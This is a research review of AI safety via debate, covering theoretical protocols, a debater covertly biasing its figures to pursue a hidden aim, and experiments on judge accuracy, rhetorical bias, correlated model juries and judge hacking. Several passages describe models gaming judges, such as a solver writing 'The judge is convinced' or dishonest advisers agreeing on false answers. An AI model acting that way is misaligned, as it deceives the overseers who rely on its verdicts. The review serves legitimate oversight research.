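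### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by requiring Alice to write out an argument so complete that a patient enough person could check every step. She can no longer just assert that RSA-2048 has no factor below *X*. She would have to show it, for instance by doing one division after another, and she would never finish. If she produces a complete argument, Bob can check each step and point to any mistake, and the judge examines only the step he points to.

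The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. For an argument of *T* steps, the honest debater's work grows roughly as *T* log *T*, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with *T*.

A second version allows for disagreement between people. Suppose Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out because its method is flawed. She has to state how likely a person is to agree about the flaw, say 75 per cent. If Bob disputes this figure, the judge asks human raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her about the flaw is close enough to 75 per cent.

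Small errors in such figures can add up over a long argument, so the number of judgements needed depends on a quantity *K*. If no rater's probability of agreeing shifts by more than one percentage point, the probability of the final conclusion shifts by less than *K* points. The number of judgements grows as *K*² but doesn't depend on the argument's length. With *K* = 1, the judge has to detect errors as small as 1/600, which takes about 20 million human judgements on the disputed step under the published protocol's constants.

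The larger limitation is that many well-founded beliefs have no complete written justification. To fully justify confidence in a program, a programmer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. An experienced engineer may be rightly confident that a design is sound but unable to give an argument that a layperson could check line by line.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

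Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, go back to following a single branch of an argument, but they no longer ask Bob to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns an initial reward if her answer matches a random draw made with Bob's probability.
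2. Alice breaks the question into subclaims and says whether Bob's probability was too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. Alice gains if these new probabilities imply that his earlier one was wrong in the direction she named, and loses if they imply the opposite.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim, which becomes the question for the next round.
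6. In the last round, the judge answers the small question that remains. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from that answer, and in which direction.

In the factoring example with ten ranges, exactly one range contains a factor. Bob gives each claim that a range has no factor a 90 per cent chance of being true, and says that the ten claims can't all be true. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either. If the judge could check a range directly and Alice said that 90 per cent was too low, she would gain 0.1 nine times in ten and lose 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. She also gets no initial reward for answering "prime", because Bob has run the test and given that answer a probability of zero.

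A dishonest Bob can use the same trick against a sound argument. If Alice makes 100 true subclaims that are all necessary for her conclusion, Bob can say that exactly one is false and give each a 99 per cent chance of being true. Her conclusion would then have to be wrong, yet she can gain only 0.01 by disputing any one of his estimates.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require Alice's arguments to be stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most *ρ*ε. The argument with 100 necessary subclaims has a *ρ* of 100. Now suppose Alice argues that a drug works because most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so *ρ* is only 4. Bob can't cast serious doubt on the conclusion without giving the supporting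 studies probabilities that are far too low, and Alice can profit from that.

The stakes rise by a factor of *ρ* each round, so an honest Alice who exposes Bob gains more than she lost in earlier rounds. If she can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable, her expected score over *d* levels of subclaims is at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), whatever Bob does. For any strategy Alice adopts, Bob has one that limits her average score to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. Training that finds the best strategies should therefore lead her to answer correctly.

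Three researchers found and corrected an error in how the first version of the proof defined stability, then joined as co-authors. Even in the corrected version, the computation Bob needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, and ten subclaims already multiply it by about a billion. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, not for each one.

If Alice knows the right answer but has only an unstable argument for it, she loses. This makes the protocol less useful but not unsafe, because it causes the judge to reject some true answers but not to accept false ones. Mathematical proofs are an obvious example, since a single wrong step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking proofs by computer in the Lean proof language and keeping debate for less exact evidence.

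### Rejecting fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger guarantees for the same kind of problem with simpler rules. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can win immediately by showing that her argument is too fragile, meaning its *ρ* is above an agreed limit. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that subclaim. The judge checks only the last subclaim.

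If Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single bad paper would reverse the majority, so Bob would have to check all 50. He can object that a majority this narrow is too fragile. If she says that two thirds of the papers support her and she is wrong about the majority, at least a quarter of the papers she counts must be false support. Bob then has at least a one in four chance of finding false support by checking one of those papers at random.

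Li and colleagues prove that a debate with *d* levels catches a wrong answer with probability at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ. With a *ρ* of 4 and three levels, this minimum is 1 in 64, so about 300 debates are enough to catch a wrong answer 99 per cent of the time. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims, an exhaustive check would have to cover 970,299 claims at the third level.

The guarantee covers every individual question, and each debater's best strategy is to follow the rules honestly, whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, Bob's winning strategy can depend on Alice's in complicated ways, which makes it harder to find through training. But a single debate still gives a weak training signal, because in the worst case Alice wins 63 of 64 debates with a wrong answer, compared with all 64 with a right one.

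Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do fundamentally better. If every available argument has a sensitivity of at least *ρ* at each level, Bob and the judge together need on the order of *ρ*ᵈ human judgements to find a flaw they can't otherwise locate. A better protocol would have to use some knowledge of how people judge or of what the debaters can work out.

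The judge may not need Bob when an argument isn't fragile. Chen and colleagues point out that debate relies on two equally capable systems, one of which is truthful. They construct proofs that need only one prover, for computations whose result stays the same when a small share of the human answers are wrong. If the result can survive 1 per cent of those answers being wrong, the judge needs a fixed multiple of 100 spot checks. However, everyone has to agree on the whole computation at the start, whereas in a debate Alice can work out her argument as she goes along.

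### Honest debaters with another aim

Even when the judge reaches the correct verdict, a debater can choose among many winning arguments. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives an example in which Alice, a debater, has to show that a bridge is unsafe. She can do so honestly while choosing evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about.

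Holland and colleagues study this in the 2023 protocol, where Alice states a probability at every step. They let her shift each figure slightly up or down, depending on the answer to a hidden yes-or-no question, and prove four results:

- If the shift is small enough, her chance of winning stays close to what it would be without it. With *K* = 1, the limit is 1/2,400.
- Larger shifts make an honest Bob more likely to catch her, which limits her chance of winning.
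- The information she reveals about the hidden question grows at least in proportion to the number of steps and the square of the shift, until the transcript gives most of the answer away.
- Bob can catch smaller shifts if he may also challenge the average error over Alice's last *W* figures. The shift he can detect shrinks with the square root of *W*.

With a window of 256 figures, Bob can detect shifts down to that limit of 1/2,400. Smaller shifts still go undetected, and longer windows give the judge more work. The remedy also targets a constant bias in one direction, so Alice might evade it by varying her method. Holland and colleagues measure how much information the transcript contains, not whether a judge notices it or changes a later decision because of it. Their result shows that accurate verdicts don't rule out hidden aims, but it doesn't show how much harm those aims would do.

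### The answers the judge still has to get right

Each of these debate protocols ends with the judge answering a small question, and the proofs assume that the answer is right, or at least that people would give it with a known probability. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* splits this assumption into two requirements. People's systematic errors about the world must stay within some bound, and so must the systematic errors of any model that imitates them. Random errors matter less for training.

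Even random errors would complicate the protocol of Li and colleagues. If the judge got 1 per cent of the final questions wrong, and each debate had a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, an honest Alice would lose about 3 of 300 debates and a dishonest one about 8. The judge could no longer treat a single loss as proof of a wrong answer, and would need more debates to reliably tell an honest Alice from a dishonest one.

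A systematic error can decide a debate even if it is rare. If a judge always misjudges a kind of step that makes up one in a thousand, an honest argument of a million steps contains about a thousand such steps, and a dishonest Bob needs to point to only one.

The safety case proposes testing judges in trial debates on subjects such as mathematics, where researchers can compare verdicts with known answers. Good results there may not carry over to questions without known answers, where researchers can look for familiar biases but may miss others. A model that imitates human judges could also misrepresent them deliberately, so a developer would need evidence that it isn't capable of this. The safety case expects good human input to be one of the hardest parts to establish. It suggests letting debaters block kinds of claim that people tend to get wrong, but leaves open how low the rate of systematic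 error would have to be.

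## When does hearing both sides make a judge more accurate?

Researchers can measure a judge's accuracy on questions whose answers they already know. In the simplest trials, they use untrained debaters and test whether the judge is right more often after hearing both sides than after hearing one side or neither.

Irving and colleagues ran an early trial of debate in 2018 using pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole picture, and one argued for the right digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing inked pixels to a judge that saw nothing else. When given six random inked pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest side won on 88.9 per cent of pictures, even though a picture counted as a loss if any of the nine possible lies succeeded.

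The liar had to name its digit at the start. When it was allowed to change its claim during the game, the honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4 per cent. When the liar won, it had usually claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 could pass for an 8 because the honest debater could not reveal a blank pixel where an 8 would have ink.

### Debates about a hidden text

Later experiments used QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions about long texts. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested one-turn and two-turn debates with human debaters and judges. The debates did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy, according to Kenton and colleagues.

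In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had skilled human debaters argue about a text that they had read and the judges had not. The judges chose the correct answer 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after a consultancy, in which they heard only one side. The debates were also about a third shorter than the consultancies. Judges didn't get the same benefit from debate when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

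In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues got better results from language models. For each turn, a debater wrote several arguments, and a second model, prompted much like the judge, picked the one most likely to win. Software checked the quotations. Model judges reached 76 per cent accuracy and human judges 88 per cent, compared with 48 and 60 per cent without debate. Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were.

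Part of debate's lead over consultancy came from the choice of comparison. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael notes that the AI judge in this experiment believed the consultant about 90 per cent of the time. If a judge does that whether or not the consultant is right, and the consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time, the judge is right only half the time.

The hidden text also makes these gains hard to interpret. A judge who can't read the story learns something from every accurate quotation, and opposing debaters tend to quote the passages that matter to each side. Accuracy can therefore rise even if the judge is no better at weighing arguments. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage on these questions weakens when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that some of that advantage came from debaters finding evidence for the judge.

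An earlier study led by Zachary Kenton, *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), added tasks in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw, including mathematics, coding and logic. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned a side to argue. Compared with judges who answered the question on their own, debate improved accuracy on reading tasks where the judge couldn't see the text, but results on the other tasks were mixed.

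### A critic who is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues studied the harder case, in which the judge sees the whole problem and has to decide whether the proposer's answer is right. In their debates, the critic first agrees or disagrees with the answer, and then both sides speak for two rounds. In their consultancies, only the proposer speaks. In two shorter formats without these speeches, the judge sees either the answer alone or the answer with the critic's opening statement.

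The experiments used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A correct program must pass hidden tests. For each puzzle, the solver must work out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and produce the next grid exactly. In each of the five pairings, the debaters were better at the task than the judge.

| Task | Debaters (solve rate) | Judge (solve rate) | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate, in points (95% interval) |
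|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Debate helped on the first three pairings and had no detectable effect on the other two. The gain on the first pairing fell to 7.3 points without the four special instructions to the judge.

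Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1 because plain accuracy can make a judge that accepts every answer look better than it is. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right and the judge accepts all 100. Its accuracy is 60 per cent, although it has caught none of the 40 wrong answers. The F1 score for a class of answers combines the share of that class the judge correctly identifies with the share of answers it puts in that class that belong there. This judge scores 0.75 on right answers and 0 on wrong ones, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.375.

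Macro-F1 is also biased, as a reader pointed out in response to the June 2026 post *When does debate help a weak judge*. If half the answers are right, a judge who accepts a random half of them scores 0.50, while one who accepts a random 90 per cent scores about 0.40. Debate could therefore appear to help just by making the judge accept fewer answers.

In the large Qwen pairing, the judge accepted 79 per cent of answers after debate and 86 per cent after consultancy. Random guessing at those rates would produce an accuracy difference of only about one point. Balanced accuracy averages the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so random guessing scores 50 per cent at any acceptance rate. On the three successful pairings, balanced accuracy rose by 13 to 14 points and plain accuracy by 8 to 11, so the gains are not explained by different acceptance rates.

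The judge improved mostly on wrong answers. On the three successful pairings, F1 rose by 21 to 25 points for wrong answers and by 4 to 7 for right answers. A critic could give the judge a specific reason to reject an answer, such as an input that made the program fail.

### What the critic and judge need to be able to do

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that distinguish the successful pairings. First, the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when shown only the answer. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, so the critic had little to add.

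Hearing both sides doesn't always make a judge more accurate, even when the debater model is better at checking answers than at producing them. Every debater model had this advantage, with solve rates of 60 to 74 per cent and classification accuracy of 76 to 91 per cent.

Replacing the judge gives further evidence for the first condition. When Elasky and colleagues used Qwen3.5-122B, a model as capable as the critic, to judge the debates of the large Qwen pairing, macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.81 in consultancy but stayed at about 0.84 in debate. The gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the better judge could do most of what the critic had added without its help.

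Second, the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. The researchers reviewed transcripts to see whether the judge had worked through the answer for itself. In the successful pairings, the judge had done this in at least 88 per cent of the correct verdicts that followed a full debate or consultancy. The gpt-oss judge had done it in 82 per cent of its correct verdicts after consultancy but 31 per cent after debate. For the smallest Qwen judge, the figures were 67 per cent after consultancy and 53 per cent after debate.

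The evidence for this second condition is weaker, because these rates cover only verdicts that turned out to be right. The June post looks at what happens when the critic is wrong. On the large Qwen pairing, the judge's recall, the share of cases it correctly identifies, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is expected, since questions that fool a good critic are probably hard for the judge too. But the post concludes that judges were probably often accepting the critic's opinion without checking it. A judge who does this still becomes more accurate if the critic is usually right, but doesn't catch the critic's mistakes.

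Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairings, so they treat their explanation as a well-supported hypothesis. Both conditions failed on the same two pairings, so the experiments can't show whether each matters separately. The experiments also can't rule out gains of 3 to 5 points on those pairings. In every pairing, the judge and critic came from the same company's family of models, so they may share blind spots.

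The critic in these experiments is also less adversarial than in most debate proposals, because it can agree. The same reader objected that this makes the procedure a more complicated form of grading, and the paper accepts that its debate is not adversarial. The results therefore show the value of an independent check more clearly than the value of opposition.

### Rebuttals and one-sided arguments

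Rebuttals had no measurable benefit on the successful pairings. Judges gave the same verdict on 94 to 99 per cent of answers whether they read the full debate or only the critic's opening statement. For labelling answers, a single critique therefore works about as well and uses fewer resources. Rebuttals might still be useful in training, which these experiments didn't test.

One-sided speeches could make judges worse. *When does debate help a weak judge* adds three pairings on mathematics problems, with these macro-F1 scores:

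| Debaters and judge | Answer only | Full consultancy | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The gpt-oss judge did 6 points better after debate than after consultancy, but no better than when it saw the answer alone. The consultant's speeches had persuaded it to accept wrong answers, and the critic only reversed that effect. By contrast, the large Qwen judge did better with a critic than in either one-sided format.

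### Does a stronger critic help more?

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) tested whether a better critique helps a judge more, without training any models. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and a weaker judge scored the results. The researchers could then simulate a stronger debater by choosing the solution or critique that did best with the judge.

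They measured whether the winning solution was correct, rather than the judge's accuracy. This is closer to what matters in training, because an imperfect judge can still favour better solutions on average. Their critic had to attack every solution and could never concede.

On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing and less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this, but choosing the most damaging critique instead of an ordinary one made no measurable difference to accuracy. The main experiments covered only 28 questions, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed.

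One programming problem shows how a stronger critique can change a judge's estimate. The program had to calculate the average number of random moves a walker needs to visit every point of a figure with several arms. For a centre with two arms, each one step long, the program's formula gives 6 moves. With a weak critique, which also gave 6 as the correct answer, the judge put the program's chance of being right at 59 per cent. With a strong critique, which gave 4 as the correct answer, the estimate fell to zero.

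The program and the strong critique were both wrong. The walker's first move reaches one end, and reaching the other end takes 4 more moves on average, for a total of 5. The judge reached the right verdict by accepting a false calculation, and a similar mistake could have led it to reject a correct program.

Rebuttals improved accuracy on the programming problems and ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but reduced it on formal mathematical proofs. They may help more in this format than in the one Elasky and colleagues used, because a critic who must attack correct solutions will make false accusations that the proposer can answer.

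### Letting the advisers settle it

Another approach is to let the two sides change their answers. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two models had independently given different answers, one of them right. In the debate condition, each model had to defend its original answer for five turns. In the collaborative condition, the models looked for the crux, the specific point behind their disagreement, and each could adopt the other's answer.

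| What the judge relied on | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who never saw each other's arguments | 57.0% |
| Collaborative resolution | 62.1% |

Collaboration beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of models and benchmarks. Debate did badly even compared with choosing between the two models' answers at random, which would have been right half the time. Always following the better of the two models would have been right 64.6 per cent of the time, slightly more often than collaboration.

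In the collaborative condition, the advising models largely determined the judge's answer. They reached agreement in at least 96 per cent of cases, and GPT-4o mini, one of the judges, accepted their agreed answer 605 times out of 607. When GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 collaborated on the hardest benchmark, they often agreed on the wrong answer, and judges were right only about 38 per cent of the time, compared with about 57 per cent when the same two models advised independently.

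Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers follow instructions and reason honestly. A dishonest pair could agree on a false answer, and a judge who almost always accepts an agreement wouldn't catch it. Collaboration's advantage also depended on having a weak judge. With GPT-4o and Claude as advisers, the weakest judges did about 6 points better with collaboration, while stronger judges did about 3 or 4 points better with debate.

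### Choosing a comparison and testing the judge

Comparing debate with assigned-side consultancy measures how well debate protects a judge from an adviser who is wrong half the time. This is useful if the designer expects such advisers, but it helps little in deciding whether to add a critic to a system that already gives its best answer. A fairer baseline for that decision is a judge who sees the same answer without any speeches. In the mathematics experiments, the gpt-oss judge's entire gain from debate disappeared against this baseline.

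A debate also uses more computing power than a single answer, so its benefit might come from the extra computation instead of the criticism. Elasky and colleagues tested this on programming problems by adding a second independent consultant. The addition made no significant difference to the judge in the large Qwen pairing and lowered the macro-F1 of the judge in the smaller one by 5.6 points. Using a stronger judge was a much better alternative, and a designer who can afford one should compare it with debate.

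Before relying on a judge, a designer can have the critic and judge separately classify a sample of answers known to be right or wrong. If the critic is no more accurate than the judge, the results on code suggest that debate will add little. The designer can then give the judge critiques known to be false. Suppose the judge accepts 90 of 100 correct answers when it sees them alone, but only 45 when each comes with a false objection. The objections have then halved the number of correct answers it accepts. Using the same answers in both conditions keeps question difficulty from distorting the comparison, since critics tend to be wrong on harder questions.

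The sample is useful only if its labels are right. In an earlier experiment by Elasky and Nakasako on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, debate seemed to make the judge accept 90 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 30 per cent when it saw the answer alone. They traced the difference to faulty tasks and tests. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and last day of a period, but its test required one date fewer. Both debaters wrote programs that followed the instructions and the judge accepted them, but the test marked them wrong. An automated review found at least one problem in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

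## What misleads human and model judges, and do panels correct it?

A judge may believe whichever debater sounds more expert, even when the other has better evidence. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) measured how far rhetoric alone can sway human judges.

### Rhetoric in detective debates

The researchers built debates from four detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers had found most suspicious. Each debater had three turns, in which it set the scene, made its case and rebutted the other side, using only facts from the story. Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's case and rebuttal with one of four techniques:

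- **Anchoring:** changing where earlier information comes up again, to exploit people's tendency to stick with what they heard first.
- **Verbosity:** adding another supporting reason and more words.
- **Fallacies:** using flawed reasoning, such as a straw man or a false dilemma.
- **Jargon:** using technical or legal language that adds no information.

Each story has one unaltered debate and two versions of each technique for each side, which makes 68 debates in all. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

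The techniques shifted judgements by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95 per cent interval 2.9 to 14.2). This is about half the gap between the first speaker's win rates, which were 67 per cent when it used a technique and 50 per cent when its opponent did. Both liars and truthful debaters could benefit from the techniques.

The estimates for single techniques were 11.1 points for verbosity, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. None was statistically significant, and the study found no evidence that their effects differed. The study assigned only about 80 people to each technique, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

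Liu and colleagues also selected the debates, keeping a rewritten version only if it swayed at least one of six language models towards the rewritten side and none the other way. The result therefore probably overstates the effect of jargon or extra length in an ordinary debate. It is more relevant to training, where a debater also keeps whatever works. However, a debater trained on human verdicts would select arguments that work on people rather than on language models, so its effect could be larger.

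The experiment is also limited as evidence about debate because the researchers rewrote one side's turns but left the opponent's unchanged. The opponent's rebuttal therefore answered the original case and couldn't point out a straw man or empty jargon in the new one. The results show that rhetoric can work when nobody exposes it, but the experiment didn't test how well it works when the opponent can respond to it.

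Only 30 per cent of participants correctly identified the side that had used a technique. Those who did chose that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else. Noticing the technique may have protected them. But they were asked which side had used it after they gave their verdict, so some may have found fault with the side they had already rejected.

Speaking order may matter more than any of the four techniques. Participants were right 63 per cent of the time when the speaker accusing the real culprit went first and 41 per cent when that speaker went second. So the first speaker won 63 per cent of the time when right and 59 per cent when wrong. However, the order was fixed within each story, so part of the gap in accuracy may exist because two of the four stories were easier.

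### Errors in following the argument

Judges also make mistakes that have little to do with style. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues' study of hidden-text debates, sorts human judges' mistakes by cause. In 38 per cent of mistaken debate verdicts, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater. In 29 per cent, the dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition, and in 25 per cent the judge ended the debate after one round. Superficial behaviour by the debaters was a cause in only 13 per cent.

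In consultancy, 52 per cent of mistakes involved a judge who failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In debate, an honest opponent can supply that evidence, but the judge still has to pay attention to it.

Model judges can also fail to act on a correct rebuttal. Kenton et al. examined 12 debates on a logic task in which their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose the wrong side. The judge's logical errors caused 11 of the 12 mistakes, although the losing debater had often identified the flaw in the winner's argument. On another set of questions, half of the 12 mistakes arose because the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater interpreted it to suit its answer.

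These transcripts date from 2024, but judges in more recent experiments still tend to accept too many wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues found that accepting wrong answers accounted for at least 70 per cent of judges' errors in 14 of the 20 combinations of models and format they reviewed. The weakest Qwen judge's errors were split more evenly between accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones.

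Presentation affects model judges too. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a preference for longer answers, sensitivity to answer order, and judgements skewed by the judge's own style. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the solver learned the cruder trick of writing remarks such as "The judge is convinced".

Oisin Suttle and David Lillis ran a simulated legal contest using evidence from real court cases. Suttle told Legal Futures, in *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*, that the arguments put to AI models substantially shaped their legal conclusions. A hearing would be pointless if no argument could move the judge, but a judge is too persuadable when the advocate's skill, rather than the law and facts, changes the result.

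### Judges who start out wrong

People also bring their own beliefs to a debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate can correct those beliefs. The study covered 10 scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft, with 10 pairs of true and false statements on each.

Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably also believe that US policy in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research. The researchers balanced each condition so that about half the judges held the true general belief about their topic and half the false one. Judges chose between two specific statements and gave their confidence from 0 to 100, then read a debate and answered again. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and each side had three turns of up to 100 words per turn.

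The researchers collected 507 human judgements across five conditions. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, or from 38 to 53 correct judges out of 92. In consultancy, accuracy did not change significantly, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

The improvement with debate was significant, but the judges started below chance. If the debate had only made them abandon their beliefs and guess, accuracy would have risen to 50 per cent. Their final accuracy was 57.6 per cent, but with 92 judges the margin of error is about 10 points, so this is not clearly better than guessing. In a separate condition, judges read a debate on one statement and then answered a question about a related one. Their accuracy was 58.4 per cent, also not significantly above chance.

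For model judges given no particular belief, the results were mixed:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's decline were significant. The larger models probably knew many of the answers already, so they had less room to improve. Even after its decline, Claude Sonnet 4 was right far more often than the people were. The paper's title therefore contrasts people who started with many false beliefs with models that mostly started with true ones.

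To make the comparison fairer, Carro and colleagues instructed some model judges to hold a true or false general belief. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3 to 60.1 per cent and GPT-4o's from 53.8 to 60.9 per cent. It hardly changed Claude Sonnet 4's overall accuracy, lowering it from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent when the model had been given a false belief and raising it from 91.4 to 93.4 per cent when the belief was true.

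But the instructions told the judges both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept a false belief may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to understand the debate.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues also divided human and model judges by their initial beliefs. Carro and colleagues compare the two studies. People gained more from debate in the 2026 study, but they also started from lower accuracy. Models given human personas did better than both people and ordinary model judges in the 2025 study, while models given beliefs came close to human accuracy in the 2026 study. Debate did better than consultancy in the 2025 study, but not in the 2026 study when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge.

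### The arithmetic of majority votes

A designer might use several judges in case one is misled. Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata make a theoretical case for this in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues that diverse juries might reduce the risk. It also predicts that majority voting will preserve any error the jurors share.

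The case for juries goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published the first jury theorem in 1785. Suppose each judge is right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent. In a panel of three, all three judges are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78 per cent of the time. With nine judges, the majority is right 90 per cent of the time.

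Now suppose each judge is still right 70 per cent of the time, but one debate in five contains a trick that fools every judge. In the other debates, each judge is independently right 87.5 per cent of the time. A panel of three is right in 77 per cent of all debates and a panel of nine in just under 80 per cent, which is the limit for a panel of any size.

If the panel's verdict is the reward, training will also make the trick more common. Adding judges can even make the verdict less accurate. If the trick only lowers each judge's accuracy to 40 per cent, a majority of three is right 35 per cent of the time and a majority of nine 27 per cent.

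A jury can help if its members have different weaknesses. If jargon fools only one of three judges, the honest debater still wins two votes to one. To win, the dishonest debater has to find an argument that fools two judges.

### How independent are model judges?

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much independent information a panel of nine models from seven companies provides. The models' main task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority answer of 100 people counted as correct.

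The calculation starts with the average correlation between the judges' errors, written φ. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if every judge errs on the same items. The number of effective votes from *k* judges is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

On the main dataset, φ was 0.391, so nine judges provided 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, effective votes. An unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would provide only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. Human raters were more independent, providing 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes across the three datasets.

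A majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0 per cent of the time, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. The best single model was right 71.8 per cent of the time, and on the other two datasets it beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Giving better judges more weight recovered at most 11 per cent of the lost accuracy.

Unanimous verdicts from the nine judges were also right only 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas unanimous verdicts from nine independent judges would have been right almost every time. Under ancient Jewish law, a unanimous vote by the Sanhedrin to convict led to acquittal. *When Consensus Acquits* explains such a rule by the possibility that something has captured the judges. If a debater has found a trick that works on every judge, the designer should expect a unanimous verdict.

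Kohli's judges did not read debates, and some of their shared errors may be cases where models read an ambiguous sentence differently from most people. But *SLMJury* (2026) found a similar pattern when small models judged whether answers were correct. The best three-judge panel was right 89.61 per cent of the time, compared with 89.55 per cent for the best single judge, which cost a third as much.

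Disagreement among judges doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent or that a vote will be useful. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) used a jury of models to judge 60 debates and instructed the jury to ignore speaking style and rhetoric. Only 38.3 per cent of the jury's decisions were unanimous, and the paper based its main conclusions on other evidence.

### Panels that vote and panels that talk

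Carro and colleagues tested both human panels and model panels. For the human panels, they combined individual answers into group votes after the experiment. In weighted voting, each vote counts in proportion to the judge's confidence, so one judge who favours Bob with a confidence of 90 outvotes two who favour Alice with 40 each.

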